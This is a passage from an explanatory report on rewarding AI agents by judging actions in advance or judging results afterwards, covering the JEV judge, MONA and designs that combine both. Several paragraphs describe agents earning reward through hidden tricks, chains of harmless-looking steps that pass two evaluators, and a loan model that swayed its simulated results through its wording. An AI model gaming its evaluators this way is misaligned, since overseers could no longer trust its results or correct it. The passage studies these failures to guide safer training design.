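Seeing the whole record was most useful when the researchers asked about the action. A judge who knows how a task ended will give nearly the same answer for every action when asked whether the task will succeed. When asked that question, JEV scored actions that achieved part of the goal only 0.05 higher than actions that did nothing, compared with 0.36 higher when asked whether the action had helped. The researchers also tried to prevent outcome bias by telling JEV not to dismiss useful progress because the task later failed, or excuse a needless detour because it later succeeded.

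The figures for training on results alone come from an earlier paper, so comparisons with them are less reliable than comparisons among the four kinds of judgment. Among those four, the gaps of 3 to 4 points between the best method and the next best are still uncertain, because the researchers tested each trained model three times but do not report repeating the training.

JEV completed 42.9 percent of the household tasks when it chose the actions itself, and the model it helped to train completed 82.9 percent. A judge who sees the results can therefore teach an AI to do things the judge cannot do, which is hard to do with approval given in advance. But the judges were AI models, and the software could determine exactly whether each task had succeeded. The study does not test whether training with human judges would produce as much improvement, or what happens when an agent can get a good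 result through a hidden trick.

### Designs that use both judgments

One modest way to combine judging actions with judging results is to show evaluators only what happens immediately after an action. In the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' announcement, one of the researchers recommended this for agents that use a computer. An evaluator who carelessly approved a click on a restaurant's menu, when the agent should have clicked on the booking page, would see the wrong page open and could correct the rating. This requires steps too small to contain a whole trick. Evaluators must also remember what the later steps are for, since an immediate result, such as a cold mug in a cabinet, can look like progress when it isn't.

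A developer could instead use hindsight for advice and foresight for everything the agent does itself. When an agent recommends a television, the evaluator would see how the purchase turned out. When it writes tests or summaries that its own later steps depend on, the evaluator would rate them without seeing their results. The simulated results would have to be facts that the agent can't alter, such as a television's resolution. If the agent could influence the simulation through its wording, as the loan model did, the advice would need foresight ratings too.

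Another possibility is to reward the agent only if one evaluator approved the action in advance and another approved the result. Suppose the first evaluator misses 40 percent of bad actions and the second misses 30 percent. Both would miss only 12 percent if their mistakes are unrelated, but the figure could be as high as 30 percent if the same things fool them both. Training would also favour whatever passes both checks, including tricks made of steps that each look harmless. To keep MONA's protection, the developer would have to stop the reward for a later result from reinforcing earlier steps.

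Developers could also train the AI only on ratings that evaluators give before they see any results. The evaluators would later find out what the actions led to, as the forecasters in the tournament did, and their next ratings should improve. But they could learn the wrong lesson. If they notice that summaries written in a certain tone lead to accurate loan decisions, and nobody tells them why, they may begin to approve of that tone. They would need to know why each result happened as well as how good it was, so someone would have to investigate the successes as carefully as the failures.
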